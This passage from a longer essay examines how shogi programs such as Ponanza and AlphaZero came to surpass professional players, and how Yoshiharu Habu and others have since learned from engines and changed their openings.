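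The match results alone could not establish even this. Over the three team matches, the programs won nine games, lost five and drew one. If the two sides had been equally strong, the programs would still have had about a one in five chance of winning at least nine of the 14 decisive games. The opponents were also not top professionals, whom the declaration defined as players who had held several titles such as Meijin or Ryūō for some years. According to the declaration itself, no such player had faced a program since the project began.

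The claim therefore depends on an analysis of playing strength, for which the declaration cites an article by Yoshiyuki Kotani. That article appeared in August 2014, so the date of February 2015 was presumably a projection. The society's statistical estimate may well have been right, but nobody had yet tested it in actual games.

### Ponanza's win over the Meijin

The format changed in 2016, when the winner of a new professional tournament, the Eiō, began playing two games against the best program. This was Ponanza, which Issei Yamamoto had named after Bonanza. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, from 2014 he also had it play against itself to find better weights than those learned from professional games. Ponanza still started from those games, unlike AlphaZero, the self-taught program that DeepMind announced in December 2017.

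Takayuki Yamasaki, the first Eiō, lost both games in 2016. Each lasted two days, the format Habu had joked about in 1999. The next Eiō was Amahiko Sato, who also held the Meijin title. Ponanza beat him on 1 April and 20 May 2017, and the Denō-sen ended after those games. Kimura says the organisers chose five hours a side because three was too short and six would tire a human player. He thinks Sato had every chance to play at full strength and that professionals had to accept the result.

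Ponanza had now won all seven of its Denō-sen games since 2013. A player only as strong as its opponents would do that less than once in a hundred attempts. Picking out the most successful program afterwards is a little unfair, but Ponanza won the last four games after it had already qualified as the best program.

Habu entered the Eiō tournament in 2016 and reportedly lost to Sato in the semi-final, two wins short of playing Ponanza in Sato's place. He never played an official game against a program, and he appears in none of the 21 games Takizawa lists as the main ones between professionals and programs from 2007 to 2017.

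### Was 2015 the right year?

Judging by Shin'ichi Sato's defeat, Habu's date was two years too late for a program beating any active professional, and judging by Amahiko Sato's, it was two years too early for one beating the reigning Meijin. If the society's declaration is correct, Habu was exactly right about when programs would overtake the top professionals as a group, but the declaration relied on a projection.

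The date of the Meijin's defeat is the least informative of these because it depended on when the association let a Meijin play. Hiroyuki Iida, the professional turned researcher behind TACOS, said in a 2014 lecture that programs could beat professionals even after giving up a rook. Kimura, who was in the audience, wondered what Iida was talking about. He thought the two sides were about equal, and put the truth somewhere between his view and Iida's. In 2018, he thought Ponanza might have passed the professionals early in the series. If so, a program could probably have beaten a Meijin before 2017, closer to Habu's date.

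Takizawa reported Habu's answer as a forecast of Habu's own defeat, and read that way it can't be judged right or wrong. Habu would very probably have lost to Ponanza in 2017, since Sato, who lost to it twice, had taken the Meijin title from him in 2016. The evidence that he would have lost in 2015 is weaker, because he still held four titles that spring and the only professional Ponanza played that year was Yasuaki Murayama, a 7-dan.

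## Habu on learning from engines, 2017 to 2026

In December 2017, about half a year after Ponanza beat the Meijin, the London company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself shogi without seeing any human games and had then beaten the reigning champion program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, which worked for chess and Go as well. Professionals had by then stopped playing public matches against programs, and most of what Habu said about engines after that concerns how a player can learn from them.

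### How AlphaZero differs from Deep Blue

Deep Blue's evaluation function was largely handmade, and Bonanza's was fitted to professional games. AlphaZero instead uses a neural network, a large mathematical function whose weights start out random. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move, which is an estimate of how promising the move is, and a value *v* between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).

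AlphaZero also replaces alpha-beta with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds the tree one line at a time. At each step, the program favors moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good scores and that it has not tried often. When the line reaches a new position, the network scores it, and the program uses this score to update the average for each move that led there. After thousands of lines, it plays the move it has tried most.

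To train the network, the program plays against itself. Each game ends with a result *z* of +1, 0 or −1, and the program then adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts. For a position the network scored at +0.5, the term is 2.25 if that side went on to lose and 0.25 if it won. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities *p* towards *π*, the proportions in which the search tried each move. The search looks ahead and the network does not, so *π* is usually the better guide. The network gradually learns to pick out moves that it once needed a search to find, and the next search starts from better guesses. The last term keeps the weights small, as Hoki's penalty did in Bonanza.

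This took a great deal of hardware. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published by Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *Science* in December 2018, describes the final version, in which 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generated training games for about 9 hours in chess and 12 in shogi. Each game needed its own network, and Plaat points out that one trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

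During a game, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, roughly 3,000 times fewer than Deep Blue. In three minutes it could examine about 11 million positions, with which even an ideal alpha-beta search would look only seven plies ahead in shogi. AlphaZero needed so few because its network picked out the moves worth examining. Early chess programmers didn't know enough to make this kind of selection work, but AlphaZero learned how from its own games.

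### The matches against Stockfish and Elmo

DeepMind tested AlphaZero against Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 computer chess championship, and Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion.

| Published | Time allowed | Chess, against Stockfish | Shogi, against Elmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 minute a move | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| 2018 | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 91.2 per cent won |

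The 2017 conditions could be criticized. The programs had a fixed minute for each move, so they could not spend longer on difficult positions the way Deep Blue did on its bishop move in 1997. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already searched, although it examined about 4 billion positions per move. The version of Stockfish used was also a year old.

The 2018 tests addressed most of these complaints. Stockfish ran on the same number of processor cores as in its championship and could manage its own time. AlphaZero also beat a newer Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. But its score against the 2016 version fell from 64 per cent to 57, or from an advantage of about 100 Elo points to about 50. Chance would not easily explain a drop that large, so the critics were probably right that the first match had overstated AlphaZero's advantage, though AlphaZero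 was still the stronger program.

The hardware objection is harder to answer, because AlphaZero ran on four specialised processors that Stockfish could not use, and there is no agreed way to compensate for such differences in hardware. The shogi result is less vulnerable to this objection, because AlphaZero still won 46 per cent of its games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time. Elmo was no longer clearly the best shogi program, having finished outside the top five in a November 2017 tournament, but AlphaZero also beat another strong program, Aperyqhapaq, by a wide margin.

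In chess, programs using the older kind of search soon recovered. In February 2019 Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, by 50½ to 49½. In 2020 Stockfish added a small neural network of a type first developed for shogi.

### Habu on AlphaZero's king

DeepMind announced AlphaZero's full results on 6 December 2018 in Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *AlphaZero*, which included a comment from Habu. He said that some of the program's moves, such as bringing the king to the centre of the board, went against shogi theory and looked dangerous to a human, yet AlphaZero stayed in control. To him this showed "that there are new possibilities for the game".

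Habu's comment appeared in the company's own announcement, where unfavourable comments are not usually printed, but he had studied the games and selected ten of them for publication. His observation is also specific enough to compare with what chess players noticed. Peter Heine Nielsen, who coaches the Norwegian world champion Magnus Carlsen, found that AlphaZero gave weight to the king's mobility, the number of squares it can move to. Akira Watanabe, a former Japanese chess champion who shares his name with the shogi player, explains Nielsen's reasoning in *「チェス研究」序論* ("An introduction to chess studies"): checkmate requires taking away the king's last squares, so it makes sense to keep plenty of them. In 2019 Carlsen castled towards the more exposed side of the board in a position where everyone before him had castled towards the sheltered side.

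Habu did not make this connection himself, and he mentioned neither chess nor Deep Blue in his comment. Kasparov, whom DeepMind quoted in the same announcement, was delighted that AlphaZero played in a dynamic style "much like my own", and said that people could learn from the knowledge such machines produce.

### From checking mates to consulting evaluations

Habu was more reserved about engines in general. In *Yoshiharu Habu and the A.I. Generation* (2018), a Japanese television documentary, he agreed that they were strong but said players should not treat them as absolutely correct. He argued that software becomes obsolete within a year, so the current version must have faults too. That argument is sound but limited, because a fault that next year's engine can exploit may be invisible to any human.

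The next summer, Habu described how his own use of software had changed. Business Insider Japan's *Shogi Master Yoshiharu Habu Reveals How Deep Learning Is Transforming the Game* (2020) is dated July 2020 on the website of Ricoh, an office-equipment maker, but it refers to a tournament starting on 1 July 2019 as still to come. Until a few years earlier, Habu had used software only to check mating lines, but now he also looked up its evaluations of positions in games that interested him. He called these figures "probabilistic" and said that following the software's suggestions for more than a dozen moves had quite often ended badly.

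This can happen even if every suggestion is correct, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a player must find the one right move twelve times in a row to keep his advantage, and he finds it 95 per cent of the time. He will keep the advantage in only 54 per cent of such games, but an engine that hardly ever misses would rate the position as nearly won.

In January 2022 Habu discussed the same problem with Sota Fujii, who is 32 years younger and now holds six major titles. Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, published their conversation as *対局というコミュニケーション* ("The game as communication"). Fujii said an evaluation measures how easily an AI would win from a position, which may differ from how easily a person would. Habu added that a player with an 80 per cent chance of winning on screen may feel that the game is much closer, and that a single second-best move can reduce a 90 per cent chance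 to 5 per cent.

He also explained why he did not find engine games beautiful. He thought people see beauty in moves that follow smoothly from one another, but an engine picks the highest-rated move each time, so ten or twenty of its moves in a row may show no discernible plan. He allowed that human taste might change. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who studied AlphaZero's chess games, had instead found "a very human sense of consistent purpose" in them. Both may be right, since they were judging different programs in different games.

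In 2019 Habu also said that nobody yet had a method for learning from engines, and that developing one would take five to ten years. He expected younger players to find it easier. By April 2026 he was still working by trial and error himself. In *AIと未知* ("AI and the unknown"), a short essay he dictated to an interviewer, Habu (2026) says that even experienced professionals now tend to make mistakes when an opponent's unexpected move takes them out of their preparation. He says players used to climb the mountain one step at a time, but a player who has left the thinking to an engine feels as if a helicopter had set him down at about 1,000 metres and someone had told him to climb from there.

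The image describes a player who has the position but not the reasoning that leads to it. Preparation can now take players very far into a game. In News On Japan's *What AI Cannot Replace* (December 2026), Fujii described games that move quickly through nearly 100 moves, when many professional games last little longer than that.

The 2018 documentary includes a game that partly fits Habu's description. Masayuki Toyoshima, who had given up study groups with other players to work with software, was challenging Habu for the Kisei title. In the fourth game, Habu dropped a pawn deep in his camp. Toyoshima had studied the move many times but had not expected anyone to risk it. He spent 32 minutes on his reply and 49 on a later move, then chose wrongly in a hurry and lost. But after cutting back his work with software, he won the deciding game with the help of a rook move that Habu had not considered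 and did not think had come from an engine.

Habu wrote that someone who brings their own questions to an engine can improve without a teacher, and might well learn in six months what used to take five years. He offered this as a possibility and gave no measurements. He did not conclude that engines weaken people's thinking, though he also suggested deliberately practising without one and debating positions with other people.

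### Openings and audiences after the machines won

Official game records show how far professionals have followed the engines. Noboru Kosaku, in *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響* ("How the evolution of shogi AI affected the choice of openings in official games"), counted openings from April 2011 to March 2022. Shogi openings divide into those where both rooks stay on their original side and those where at least one player swings the rook across the board, called ranging rook. In yagura, traditionally, both players first build a solid castle around the king. In the side pawn capture, one rook takes a pawn early and the game becomes sharp. His counts give these shares of all official games:

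| Opening | 2011 | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagura | 9% | 13% | 5% | 15% |
| Side pawn capture | 12% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| Bishop exchange | 16% | 16% | 18% | 18% |
| Double wing attack | 5% | 6% | 9% | 16% |
| Ranging rook, all forms | 52% | 42% | 45% | 40% |

(Years run from April to March.)

Kosaku sees little influence before about 2014, because most programs had learned from professional games and played the same openings as professionals. The clearest case came in 2017. That May, a version of Ponanza won at a tournament with gangi, an old formation that leaves the king near the centre with room to escape on both sides. Professionals played gangi 120 times that year, mostly after the tournament, up from 23 the year before. Yagura almost disappeared as engines found early attacks against it, then returned in a different form, with players attacking before castling. In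 a 2021 title game, Fujii left his king on its starting square, which textbooks warn against.

Ranging rook is the exception. Professionals still play it, although several strong engines deduct 100 to 200 points, roughly one or two pawns on Bonanza's scale, just for moving the rook across. Kosaku writes that the opening's use did not fall markedly, but his own figures show a drop from 52 to 40 per cent of games. Most of that drop came before 2015, when by his account engines had hardly begun to influence openings. He suggests that ranging-rook games last longer and so give the player who is slightly worse more chances to recover. Fujii's games support the claim about length, averaging about 120 moves against ranging rook and about 105 in his other openings. Whether longer games produce more comebacks is untested.

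Chess players had prepared with engines for years before AlphaZero, but found them hard to imitate. Watanabe, the chess champion, recalls an Australian champion telling him in 2008 that people should learn from the way computers play, and doubting that they could. AlphaZero's games were easier to learn from. It gave up pawns for active pieces and pushed a pawn up the edge of the board to hem in the enemy king. Carlsen took up similar ideas and said in 2019 that he had become "a very different player in terms of style". Sadler also found that AlphaZero was bad at sitting still and defending a poor position, a weakness that people will recognise.

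Deep preparation has led to many draws in chess, a problem shogi has largely escaped. All twelve long games in the 2018 world championship match were drawn, and players have turned to faster games, random starting positions and rule changes such as a ban on castling, which DeepMind tested with AlphaZero. In shogi, only 55 official games in 2021 ended in repetition or deadlock, while 2,721 produced a winner. The player who moved first won between 52 and 55 per cent of games in every year of Kosaku's data, so preparation has not made the first move decisive either.

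Shogi and chess both kept their audiences. The number of official shogi games rose by 14 per cent between 2011 and 2021, and the Japan Shogi Association put its audience in the millions, though it did so in an appeal for donations. Fujii thought that on-screen evaluations had helped, because they let newcomers follow a game as they would a sport. His record run of 29 wins in 2017 also drew many people to shogi. Online chess boomed during the pandemic, and chess broadcasts use engine evaluations in much the same way.

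There is no record that Habu expected any of these changes from what had happened in chess. He made his remarks on audiences and preparation after the changes had begun. When he did compare the games, in 2019, he was talking about how people made the software. Large companies had put money into chess and Go, he said, while individual programmers had improved shogi engines by sharing code and borrowing techniques from other games.

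### Kasparov and Habu in 2026

*Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026) quotes an interview Kasparov gave to *The Washington Post* that August. Kasparov said that chess and calculation had turned out to be easy for machines, while things a toddler does easily, such as walking or recognising a face, were very hard to automate. He also said that "brute computing force" now dominated AI.

AlphaZero only partly supports this. It searched far less than Deep Blue during a game, but it needed thousands of processors for training. Shogi fits Kasparov's description less well, since Hoki wrote Bonanza on his own and the programs of 2014 beat professionals on ordinary computers. Habu's account of individual programmers improving each other's code is closer to what happened in shogi.

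Kasparov and Habu agree that a machine's effect depends on the person using it. Kasparov called it an amplifier of good and bad, and Habu called it an accelerator for people who want to improve. But Kasparov saw people with bad intentions as the real danger, while Habu worried about well-meaning people who use AI only to save effort. Kasparov (2017) wrote in *Fortune* that the new tools "will make us smarter". Habu thinks they can, if the player also works out why the engine's move is good.
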